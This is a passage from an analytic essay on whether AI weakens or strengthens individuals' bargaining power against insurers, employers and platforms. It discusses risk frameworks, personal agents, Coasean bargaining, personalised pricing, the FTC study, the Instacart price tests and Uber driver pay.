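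On this view, institutions would have time to respond, and they already have many of the tools, such as audits, liability and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to limit and recover from damage of any kind. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, AI could still give the institutions that use it a good deal of bargaining power. For example, a sales system could persuade a customer to pay $95 for an item worth $100 to her. She would not be acting against her interests in this sense, because she would still gain $5.

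"AI as Normal Technology" still lists inequality, worsening working conditions and concentration of power among the risks of AI, and argues that such risks matter more, relative to catastrophic accidents, if AI is a normal technology. Slow adoption protects people only if remedies spread at least as fast as institutions' use of AI. An insurer that already sets renewal prices by computer can install a better model without rebuilding anything. Remedies can be slow even for normal technologies. Cotton mills opened in England in the 1770s, but Parliament did not provide for professional factory inspectors until 1833.

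### Where the lists of AI risks put it

The second claim is that the risk already appears on the lists under other names. Three prominent frameworks give it partial support.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its two systemic risks are effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, initially sorted 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks into seven domains. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models that sign it must assess four named systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,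 radiological and nuclear weapons.

| What happens to the individual | International AI Safety Report 2026 | MIT AI Risk Repository | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sales system misleads her | Influence and manipulation, under malicious use | Targeted manipulation, under malicious actors | Harmful manipulation |
| She comes to depend on an AI assistant | Risks to human autonomy | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Not one of the four |
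| AI reduces the demand for her work | Labour market impacts | Inequality and declining job quality | Not one of the four |
| Her insurer works out the most she will pay and charges it | No heading of its own | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Not one of the four |

Manipulation has the best coverage. But the first two frameworks group it with malicious use, which fits a fraudster better than an insurer selling a lawful policy, and the EU code focuses on manipulation of large populations and important decision-makers. The last row has the weakest coverage, although it is the purest case of lost bargaining power. Developers following the EU code should also consider other risks, including risks to economic security and from concentrated power. But a pricing model that an insurer builds from its own records is not a general-purpose AI model, so the code would not apply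 to it, though consumer and data protection law might.

Risk categories also change between reports. The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, treated market concentration as a systemic risk with its own heading, but the 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope, does not. Whether a risk has its own heading is therefore weak evidence of how important it is or whether anyone is managing it. The best practical argument for a separate category for bargaining power is that the same customer could suffer every harm in the table at once, even if four groups of experts had each studied one of them and judged it tolerable. The best argument against it is double counting, because the new category would take most of its cases from existing ones.

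### Taking the other risks away

A removal test is a better check than headings. In this test, we assume the other recognised risks are solved and look at what harm would remain. Nobody uses AI to seize power, every AI system does what its owner wants, and many companies sell equally good AI at close to cost.

Much of the problem would remain even if AI suppliers competed. Competition among them doesn't create competition among insurers, so the only company that covers a flood zone could rent a cheap, obedient model and charge each household close to the most it would pay. A benefits agency has no competitors, and managers who wanted to save money could use an obedient system to request one more document at each stage of an appeal until most claimants gave up. Insurers and agencies would also keep the advantages that Galanter described, because they would still have thousands of cases to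 each person's one.

Workers could be worse off, because competition among AI suppliers would make it cheaper to replace them. But this loss comes from the falling value of human work, which is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* and appears on most lists as a labour market risk. To isolate bargaining power in the test, we also have to suppose that employers still need people.

If markets for insurance, housing and jobs are also competitive, much of the institutions' information advantage is worthless, because rival offers limit what a seller can charge.

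But competition would not protect people who don't shop around. Suppose it costs $600 a year to insure each of two customers. One compares prices every year and pays $500, and the other renews without looking and pays $700. The insurer breaks even. If it charged both a fair $600, the first customer would leave for a rival, and no inattentive customers would arrive to replace her. Calo reports Hanson and Kysar's argument that competition can drive out companies that refuse to exploit their customers' mistakes. In this example, the harm to the second customer is real, but the extra $100 pays for the first customer's discount, so it is a transfer between individuals rather than a shift of power to institutions.

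By this test, part of the harm would remain even without coups, misaligned AI or a monopoly in AI. But it would persist mainly where people face a single seller, employer or agency, can't afford a long dispute, or don't pay attention. Those are familiar problems of market power, unequal access to law and consumer protection, so the risk is hard to call new. It would also fall short of catastrophe, because people whose work was still needed and whose votes still counted could repair it. This is the strongest support for the second position.

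The removal test can show that lost bargaining power is unlikely to be catastrophic alone, but not how much it would add to a catastrophe with another cause. High blood pressure kills many people by causing strokes and heart attacks. It would look far less dangerous if strokes and heart attacks were ignored, yet doctors would be wrong to leave it untreated. Lost bargaining power could likewise do most of its damage by making other risks worse. In the earlier illustration, the loss of unions and legal precedents left people less prepared for automation, and the same weakness would make a coup harder to resist. The test excludes these events, which are the cases in which the weakness would matter most.

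### What AI changes in kind

People who think the risk is new reply that AI changes the kind of advantage institutions have, not just its size. They point to tailoring for each individual, a near-zero cost per person, and the delegation of decisions to AI agents.

Sellers have long tailored their approach to each buyer, by haggling or, like a good car dealer, by sizing the buyer up. Calo responds that doing this for millions of people is new, because salespeople couldn't reach that many and advertisers couldn't tailor their pitch to each one. He calls this combination of tailoring and scale "the systemization of the personal". He made the argument in 2014, years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't depend on chatbots.

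His argument still holds, and there is another reason to accept it. Uniform terms protect inattentive people. If an insurer has one price for everybody, the customers who compare prices keep it down for those who don't. With personal prices, the insurer can give the first group a discount and charge the second more. Personal prices can also weaken the collective remedies that Galanter favoured, because a hundred thousand people with different prices and different letters may struggle to show that they share a complaint. They might still succeed if they could show that a single model had produced all the prices.

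Low cost per person also removes an accidental protection. Galanter cites the idea of "reciprocal immunities", under which two parties are safe from each other's small claims because enforcing them costs too much. Suppose an insurer lets a customer's $30 late fee go because collecting it would take $40 of staff time. If an AI system can pursue her for $1, the insurer gains $29, or $2.9 million across 100,000 such customers. Galanter also cites studies of car accidents in which insurers overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones. One explanation was that fighting a small claim cost more than paying it, and that staff were under pressure to close files. An AI system that can work through every file could end those overpayments. This part of the reply also holds, but the effect works in both directions, since a customer with a cheap personal agent could pursue a $30 refund that she would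 once have forgotten about.

Delegation is the weakest of the three. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some advanced AI systems now function as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. They mean that these systems make decisions and shape people's choices on a scale once reserved for institutions, not that the systems are persons. But adding a fourth actor explains little about bargaining power. When an insurer's pricing system follows its instructions and charges a customer $100, it is exercising the insurer's power, and the insurer can replace it.

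A customer's own AI agent may be disloyal to her, but this problem also has a precedent. Calo gives the example of an estate agent who helps a buyer find a house, knows how much the buyer can afford, and earns a larger commission if the buyer pays more. Some jurisdictions impose a duty of fair dealing on such agents. But an estate agent has a few dozen clients, while a single AI assistant could act for millions of people and tilt all their decisions slightly in the same direction. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that laws built around individual rights make effects of this kind hard to challenge. Each customer might lose only a few dollars, and none could tell from her own case that the assistant was biased.

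## The case that AI will strengthen individuals

Insurers had actuaries, lawyers and call centres long before AI, while most of their customers had little more than some spare time. Optimists argue that cheap expertise from AI should therefore help customers more than insurers. A customer who could never afford a lawyer gains far more from her first competent advice than an insurer with a hundred lawyers gains from one more.

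AI could make the greatest difference in small disputes. Suppose an insurer wrongly rejects a $400 claim, and pursuing it would cost the customer $500 in time and advice. The insurer can safely ignore her. If an AI assistant cuts her cost to $20, the claim is worth pursuing even with a one-in-ten chance of winning, and the insurer has a reason to pay valid claims without a dispute.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that a personal agent could draw on experience from millions of transactions, giving every user the negotiating power of someone who makes such deals all the time. This would give a one-shotter some of the advantages Galanter found in repeat players, though she would still have only one claim at stake.

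Agents are also more patient negotiators than people. In standard models of bargaining, people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

### Cheaper bargaining

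The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could make a deal that left both better off, without a regulator. Such deals are rare because of transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding the other parties, agreeing terms and enforcing them.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that AI agents could remove most of these costs. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his account, everyone has an agent that bargains with other agents on her behalf, based on her preferences, and work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. A delivery lorry's agent would face a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. A health insurer's agent might offer a customer a discount if she lets her agent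 discourage her from buying sugary food.

His most important claim about bargaining power is that AI agents could help people form coalitions by making it cheaper to organise. Suppose extra emissions would earn a factory $300,000 and harm each of 10,000 residents by $50, or $500,000 in total. Organising the residents by hand might cost $100 per resident, or $1 million, so nobody tries and the factory goes ahead. If agents can do it for $1 per resident, the residents can bargain together.

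What they gain from this depends on the law. If they have a right to clean air, the factory can't afford their price and doesn't pollute. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents have to pay it at least $300,000, or $30 each, to stop. The air is clean in both cases, but the residents are poorer in the second. Krier accepts this and treats the starting allocation of rights as a constitutional choice. He also accepts that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash.

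Some residents might hold out for absurd prices. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each resident privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, software makes the developer a single offer, and everyone gets the same amount. A resident can sometimes gain by exaggerating, though Krier argues that honesty is the best policy because exaggerating only risks losing the deal. If three residents would accept $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000, and all of them must agree, the common payment has to be at least $5,000. The third resident can gain by claiming $6,000 if the developer would still pay everyone that much. Krier also suggests charging people a fee based on the price they name, which would discourage exaggeration. But the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite still applies to many such negotiations. It shows that when people keep their limits private, worthwhile deals can fail even if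 negotiating takes no time or money.

Krier wants to keep the state because courts would have to enforce the agents' contracts. He concedes that rulers cannot credibly promise not to exploit their power later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. He hopes that automated audits and public records of agents' deals would make abuses harder to hide. But the lack of enforcement against rulers is a serious gap in the argument as a defence against catastrophe, which would involve the kind of power that private bargains don't constrain.

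The proposal has reached small trials. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which agents would introduce people at a gathering, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) claims that AI is already collapsing transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues expect large savings, but point out that firms can still capture most of the gain from a more efficient market, especially if agents reveal enough about their users to make personalised pricing easier.

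### Agents against platforms

Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, set the terms on which people use much of the internet. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that personal agents could shift power from platforms to their users. Lazar, whose account of "power over" appears earlier, is a co-author.

An agent that works across many services makes it easier to leave any one of them. It can compare standard contracts that few people read, and choose what to show its user based on her goals rather than on what keeps her scrolling. Pattison and colleagues also expect agents to find grievances that many users share and help those users complain or leave together. Unlike the assistants in the earlier illustration, which settled every dispute privately, these agents would pool complaints, but somebody would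 have to build them to do so.

Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that people may do through an agent whatever they are entitled to do themselves. Under their proposal, platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms and would have to disclose how they treat agents. Some retailers currently block agents.

The paper concedes that unequal agents could create a new kind of inequality. Early evidence suggests that weaker agents predictably lose to stronger ones in negotiations, so richer people with stronger agents could come to dominate poorer people. Pattison and colleagues suggest giving everybody a basic agent, or using credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability, but they don't expect an easy solution. Matching agents by ability might help two people haggling over a used bicycle, but it would help an insurance customer less because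 her insurer has no reason to use a weaker agent.

### Profits from inattention

Institutions make some of their money from individuals who aren't paying attention. The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* calls this money "inattention profits". People forget to cancel subscriptions, leave reward points unused and don't refinance their mortgages when cheaper loans become available. An AI agent could deal with all of this without negotiating.

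The best evidence comes from subscriptions. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used records from a large payment card network to study ten services. When a bank replaces a card, the subscription lapses unless the customer enters the new number, so she has to decide whether she still wants it. Cancellations were much higher in the months when cards were replaced, which suggests that many people were paying for services they no longer valued. The paper estimates that obstacles to cancelling roughly double, on average, the revenue sellers get from the same initial subscribers. The 2023 version put the increase at anywhere from 14 percent to more than 200 percent.

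In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Strulov-Shlain points out that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder is enough if they forget, but if cancelling takes an hour on the phone, they need an agent that can make the call.

Some AI agents can now negotiate with companies on a person's behalf. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired technology worker in Houston who gave Muse, Meta's personal agent, access to his email. Muse noticed that a shop had cut the price of shirts he had already bought. The shop refused to match the lower price, but gave him $54.11 after Muse suggested asking for a one-time courtesy exception. Muse also phoned to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year. One case doesn't show how common such savings are, and shops may stop granting courtesy exceptions if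 large numbers of agents ask for them.

The following figures are assumptions for a single household, chosen to show how such savings might add up in the first year.

| What the agent does | Assumed saving in a year |
|---|---|
| Cancels two forgotten subscriptions at $15 a month each | $360 |
| Claims refunds and credits the household would have missed | $120 |
| Refinances a $200,000 mortgage from 6.5% to 6%, with $3,000 in fees spread over six years | $500 |
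| Switches from a $700 insurance policy to a $500 one | $200 |
| Charges $20 a month for its services | −$240 |
| Total | $940 |

The household in the earlier illustration lost $2,000 a year to AI systems that set its rent, premiums and pay. An agent like this would recover nearly half of that. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such annoyances cost people in the United States $165 billion a year, according to CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*. That figure includes both the money that companies receive and the value of people's wasted time.

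### Complaints written with AI

The largest study of actual gains, *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), examined 1,134,512 complaints about financial companies that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, between March 2015 and March 2024. A detection program classed almost none of the complaints as AI-written before the release of ChatGPT, and 9.8 percent by the end of the period. Among complaints sent after the release, companies offered relief, monetary or otherwise, in 49.3 percent of those that were probably written with AI and 39.9 percent of those that probably weren't.

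People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so the raw gap in relief between them could mislead. The researchers therefore used two facts about each complainant's postal area: how many households had internet access, and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, but neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. They estimate that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. This assumes that the two facts affected relief only through AI use, which the check on earlier complaints supports but can't prove.

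Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments in which a total of 1,010 people read complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. Complaints that ChatGPT had edited for clarity, coherence or professional tone scored about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than unedited versions with the same facts. When the two versions were equally long, the difference fell to 0.17 points.

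The researchers call AI an "equalizer" because the people who used it would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. This is encouraging, but it shows who adopted AI rather than who gained most from it. The researchers also couldn't observe how companies adapted, and polished letters may lose their effect if complaint handlers come to expect them.

Writing style may also matter less once companies use AI to judge complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite complaints in styles associated with different ages, places, education and social status, then had three AI systems decide them. Differences in style between groups changed the rate of monetary remedies by at most half a percentage point, while changes to the relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect. Priest compared AI rewrites with one another, so the results don't show how a polished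 complaint would fare against a rough original. But they suggest that an assistant will help more by finding an overlooked bank record than by correcting the grammar.

Gains can also shrink as more people use the same tool. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that help with application essays can raise a job seeker's chances of being hired, but also that AI-written applications can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right person. People making complaints compete less directly, since one customer's valid refund needn't prevent another's.

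### What the argument needs

People first need access to an agent. Muse is free, and Meta says more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one in its first six weeks. For those who can't afford a good agent, Krier suggests public vouchers modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, or a legal "right to an agent".

The agent must also be good enough for the deal it is handling. Krier is optimistic because a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But phones don't negotiate against each other, and a slightly worse negotiator might lose most of the gains from a deal. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it uses, so good representation could cost more when more is at stake. They expect the benefit of extra quality to level off eventually, which would help the poorer side.

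An agent's loyalty is harder to secure. Krier relies on competition, since users will abandon a disloyal agent if switching is almost effortless. But they have to notice the disloyalty first, and replacing an agent that has spent years learning someone's habits takes some effort. Agents that are free to use may also depend on advertising. Pattison and colleagues look to agency law, which requires human agents to be loyal, careful and obedient to the people they represent.

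Finally, the institution must have a reason to respond. The complaints that Shin and colleagues studied went through a federal regulator. A company that faces neither a regulator nor a rival can ignore even an excellent letter, and a claimant can't take her appeal to a different benefits agency. An agent also can't recover value that no longer exists. In the earlier wage example, an AI system could do a worker's job for $24 an hour, so even a perfect negotiator could not get her more than that.

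### Whether firms would win the money back

Companies will probably try to recover the money that agents save shoppers. The Business Times expects some to raise prices and others to charge agents more than human shoppers, or to offer agents slower delivery and fewer options. It concludes that the savings may be temporary.

How strong this objection is depends on who was receiving the profits from inattention. In the earlier example, an insurer breaks even by charging an attentive customer $500 and an inattentive one $700. If agents make both equally alert, both will pay $600. The inattentive household then saves $100 rather than the $200 in the table, and the other household pays $100 more. No money moves from the insurer to its customers as a group. The change might still be fair, because Einav and colleagues found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances, a sign of low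 financial sophistication.

The result is different if each customer costs only $500 to insure, because the insurer was then keeping the extra $200 as profit. If it tries to recover that money by charging everybody $600, a rival can offer $550, and agents will find the offer. Optimists reply with this argument about competition, which is strongest where customers had rivals to choose from but never looked.

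The internet's record is some reason for caution. Many economists expected online search to eliminate price differences between sellers, but Shahidi and colleagues report that this largely didn't happen. They warn that sellers may respond to AI agents by making prices more complicated. That tactic may work less well against agents, which can read a long price schedule far more easily than a person can, but sellers have also begun writing web content to influence AI systems.

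## Whether knowing more about people lets firms take more from them

A personal agent is less useful to a customer if the company already knows the most she would pay. How much the company gains from knowing this depends on how precisely it knows it, whether she can buy elsewhere, and how it uses the data.

Ten people each want a computer game that costs nothing to copy. One values it at $10, another at $20, and so on up to $100. If the seller has to charge everybody the same price, the most it can earn is $300, by charging $50. Six people buy at that price, and together they gain $150. (A price of $60 would also earn $300 but would leave the buyers only $100.) The other four go without, even though serving them would cost nothing.

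Now suppose the seller knows each person's limit and can stop people reselling the game. It charges them $10, $20 and so on up to $100. Everybody gets the game, the seller earns $550, and the buyers gain nothing. Of the seller's extra $250, $150 comes from people who were already buying and $100 comes from the four new customers.

Real sellers can only estimate these limits. Suppose each estimate is $10 too high half the time and $10 too low the other half. A seller that charges each customer its estimate will lose half its customers and earn about $225 on average, less than it made with a single price. If it charges $10 below each estimate, everybody buys, and it earns about $455. The buyers keep the remaining $95, so they gain from the seller's uncertainty.

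### When data helps buyers

Buyers can also gain when a seller knows a little about them. Suppose the seller learns only whether each person values the game at less than $50. It still charges the top six $50, but it now offers the game to the other four for $20, and three of them buy. The seller's earnings rise from $300 to $360, and the buyers' total gain rises from $150 to $180. This assumes the seller picks the lower price whenever two prices earn the same.

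*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) describes every possible result when a monopolist uses data to sort buyers into groups and sets a price for each. There are only three limits. Buyers can't lose overall, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would with the best single price, because it could ignore the data. And the two sides together can't gain more than the goods are worth beyond their cost. Any division within those limits can result from some grouping of the buyers. In a large market with the same mix of values as the example, buyers could gain anything from nothing to $250 for every ten people. In the worst case, they gain nothing and the seller still earns only $300.

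Buyers do best when groups mix people with high and low limits. Suppose 210 people hold each of the ten values, and one group contains all 210 people who value the game at $10, plus ten people from each of the nine higher values. The seller earns $3,000 from this group whether it charges $10 and sells to all 300 or charges $50 and sells to 60, so adding a few more people with low limits would make $10 the better price. Somebody in the group who values the game at $100 then gains $90. Repeating the procedure with the remaining buyers produces groups that pay $20, $30, $40 and $50. Everybody gets the game, and the seller earns no more than it did with a single price.

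A seller that controlled the data would never choose these groups. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company could create them if it held the data and wanted to help consumers, perhaps because of pressure from regulators. But a company that sold its data to sellers would want to sell as much of it as possible. The range of outcomes can also be narrower when a seller offers several products. *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) showed that a grouping that gives buyers the whole gain is guaranteed to exist only if the seller always earns the most by offering just its best product. An insurer that profits from selling both basic and premium policies wouldn't meet that condition.

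Competition protects buyers more reliably. Suppose two shops, North and South, each pay $60 for an item. Half the customers prefer North and half prefer South. Some would switch shops to save almost nothing, others only to save $20, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If each shop must charge everyone the same price, both charge $80. Neither cuts its price to attract the other's customers, because it would have to give its own customers the same discount.

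With personalised prices, South can offer one of North's customers the item for $60 without lowering the price for anyone else. North can then charge her at most $60 plus what her preference for North is worth to her. Customers pay between $60 and $80, or $70 on average, and the shops' profits halve. Most customers save money, even though the same kind of data let a monopolist take everything.

This works only if both shops know the customers equally well and customers see both offers. If only North has the data and South has to post a single price first, South's best price is $70. North then wins three-quarters of the customers and charges the most loyal of them nearly $90, more than they paid when neither shop had data. An insurer with years of records on its own customers may be in a position similar to North's. Customers who never ask for a second quote also lose the protection of competition.

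### Why two people might see different prices

Public debate often confuses three practices that can all make prices change unexpectedly.

| Practice | What determines the price | Do two people see different prices at the same moment? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | Market conditions, such as demand, supply and time | Not for that reason alone | An airline raises fares as departure approaches |
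| Randomised test | Chance | Yes | A shop shows half its customers a higher price for eggs |
| Personalised pricing | Data about the person | Yes | An insurer offers a discount only to customers it expects to leave |

A price difference between two shoppers therefore doesn't show that the seller used their personal data. The Associated Press' *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted Pricing Tools* (2026) adds the term "algorithmic pricing", which means only that software recommends or sets the price. Such software can support any of the three practices.

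Algorithms may also help a company take more from customers without knowing anything about them individually. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used an algorithm to find products whose prices it could raise because competitors would follow, and that this earned it more than $1 billion in excess profits. Amazon says the FTC's allegations "grossly mischaracterize" the tool, and the case has not gone to trial. If the allegation is true, the tool weakened the competition that protects customers in the example of the two shops.

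Some practices are hard to classify. California prosecutors alleged in 2022 that Target's app showed shoppers lower prices before they entered a store and higher ones once inside. A shopper's location is personal data, and someone already in the store is less likely to go elsewhere. But such a system could give everybody inside the store the same price without estimating the most each person would pay. Target paid $5 million to settle the case and agreed not to use location tracking to raise prices, but said it hadn't personalised prices based on customers' data or behaviour.

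### What pricing companies told the FTC

The FTC can order companies to answer questions without bringing a case against them. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight companies about tools for targeting prices. Six months later, the FTC (2025) published early findings based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. The six had at least 250 clients in total, including grocers, clothes shops and online casinos.

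The tools could collect many details about shoppers, such as their location and past purchases, how far they scrolled down a page, how much of a video they watched, and which product names they highlighted with the mouse. If a shopper sorted products from cheapest to most expensive, a tool might infer that they were short of money. Some tools could combine information from shops, apps and data brokers into a profile of one person and keep adding to it.

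Companies could use this information without changing the listed price. In one of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy gives discount codes to occasional customers but not to regular ones, because it expects the regulars to buy anyway. In another, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. Anyone comparing prices for a particular thermometer would find that everybody paid the same, but the new parent might still spend more.

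These examples were hypothetical, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. The figure of 250 clients also overstates the FTC's evidence of personalised pricing, because it includes companies that sell only to other businesses and may include shops that use the tools to set one price for a whole store.

Two of the five commissioners voted against publication. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) criticizes the FTC for publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" while staff were still collecting evidence. Ferguson later became chairman and promised a complete report, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025). But Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) says the Trump administration has since shelved the investigation.

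In the FTC's findings, several suppliers claimed that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed that they increased margins by 1 to 4 percent. The FTC did not test these sales claims. The figures also combine different sources of profit. In the computer game example, the seller's revenue rises by $250 when it learns everyone's limit, but only $150 of that comes from existing buyers. A shop's margin can also improve because software costs less than having staff set prices.

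### The Instacart test

The best-known test of a real shopping platform concerned Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union ran five tests in September 2025, using three Safeway and two Target stores. Volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. All of them chose pickup or gave the store's address for delivery, so delivery distance couldn't affect the results. Of 437 people who submitted prices, 193 provided data complete enough to analyse.

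About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7 percent, because a shopper who paid more for crackers might pay less for peanut butter. In Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

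None of this shows that Instacart personalised its prices. Volunteers fell into groups, seven of them at one store, and everyone in a group saw the same price for any given item. Age, race, sex, income and past use of Instacart did not explain the price differences to a statistically meaningful extent. Groundwork Collaborative could have missed a small effect, because it had only 193 people and no record of past use for the Safeway shoppers. But the results fit Instacart's statement that it had assigned customers to groups at random and had used no personal data to set item prices.

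The company also disputed the report's headline claim that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative got that figure by taking 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries each year. The figure would be the gap between a family that was always in the most expensive group and one that was always in the cheapest, if both bought all their groceries through Instacart. For a family that changed groups at random, much of the difference would cancel out over a year. Groundwork Collaborative didn't know what the groceries would have cost without the tests, so it couldn't say whether families lost anything on average. Instacart says some customers saw prices above the normal level and others saw prices below it.

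Random tests can still cost customers money once a seller acts on the results. Suppose the seller of the computer game doesn't know how much people value it and has been charging $30. It earns $240, and the buyers gain $280. A test at $50 brings in $300, so the seller raises the price for everybody, without using any individual's data, and the buyers' gain falls to $150. But if the seller had been charging $80, it would also have earned $240, and the same test would have led it to cut the price. A test can show that a seller's prices are too low or too high, and the Instacart evidence doesn't show which was more common.

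The investigation also found that everyone who looked at a bottle of ketchup at a Washington Safeway saw a sale price of $4.99, but the "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. The discount therefore looked larger to some shoppers. If that made them more likely to buy, the store gained by changing their beliefs about the discount rather than by learning the most they would pay.

Instacart ended its item price tests in December 2025 but still offers discounts and promotions. It had told the investigators that brands advertising on its platform may use data about shoppers' behaviour to decide who gets their discounts. Personalised discounts can have much the same effect as personalised prices, and a test that compares only item prices could easily miss them.

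### How well sellers can predict what people will pay

To personalise prices profitably, a company needs data that separates people who would pay a lot from people who wouldn't. The economist Benjamin Shiller studied whether web browsing histories could do this for Netflix subscriptions. In one draft of his work, quoted in Digitopoly's *Will Big Data Create a Personalized Pricing Nirvana for Retailers?* (2013), a person's predicted chance of subscribing ranged from close to zero to 91 percent.

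*Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016) combined such predictions with an economic model to simulate personalised pricing at Netflix. Prices based on browsing history raised simulated profits by 14.55 percent, and some people paid nearly twice as much as others. Prices based only on demographic information, such as age and income, raised profits by 0.3 percent. Browsing history was therefore much more informative than demographics, which suggests that a ban on pricing by race or sex would leave most of a company's advantage intact.

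Netflix never charged these prices, so the study shows only what browsing data might be worth. An early draft put the gain in profits at only 1.4 percent, which suggests the estimate depends heavily on how the model is built. The simulation also couldn't show how subscribers would react to learning that their neighbours paid half as much.

Fear of such reactions may hold companies back. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) describes an experiment in which sellers charged low-value customers too much because they didn't want to antagonise high-value ones. Customers generally didn't reject price discrimination, so the sellers seem to have been too cautious. If real companies find that their customers don't reject it either, personalised pricing could spread even without better technology.

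Language models may give sellers a new source of information, because customers who use personal agents have to tell those agents what they want. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones for invented customers, each with an assigned spending limit between $50 and $500. In one version, the agent received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable noise cancellation. In the other, it received the exact limit and an instruction to keep it secret. A separate AI system then read the agent's conversation with a seller and estimated the limit.

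The agent gave away more about a customer's limit when it had only a description of her than when it had a secret budget. With only a description, every extra $100 in her limit raised the estimate by about $100 on average, compared with about $21 with a secret budget. Removing details of her job and lifestyle from the conversation barely helped, because the agent still asked the sort of questions that such a customer would ask. It revealed her limit by representing her well, without disobeying any instruction.

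The estimates captured differences between customers but were often wrong about how much a particular person would pay. The average error was $48, so a seller relying on them could ask $98 from somebody willing to pay $50 and lose the sale. The customers were also fictional, and the researchers decided how much each would pay. The system may have recovered those limits because language models reflect the same assumptions about what such people spend. Real customers may not fit those assumptions. For example, a real consultant might hate spending money on headphones.

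Evidence from actual markets is rarer. Alavi and Nozari report that Dubé and Misra (2023) found that personalising prices with machine learning greatly increased sellers' profits but had mixed effects on consumers. Some people pay less when a seller can identify customers who can't afford its usual price, as in the computer game example.

### Pay

Employers similarly want to know the least that a worker will accept. If a driver for a ride-hailing platform turns down a trip for £8 but accepts the same trip for £10, her minimum is probably somewhere between the two. The platform can learn from thousands of such decisions, but the driver can't see what it would have offered if she had also refused the £10.

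Uber used to charge passengers in the UK by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing, beginning in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, so a driver no longer automatically earns more when a passenger pays more. Both depend on place, time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

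*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained their records from Uber under data protection law, with help from Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers. The table compares the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing with the year after. The researchers adjusted pay for inflation but did not deduct costs such as fuel and insurance.

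| Measure | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting all time spent available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only trips and driving to pick-ups | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

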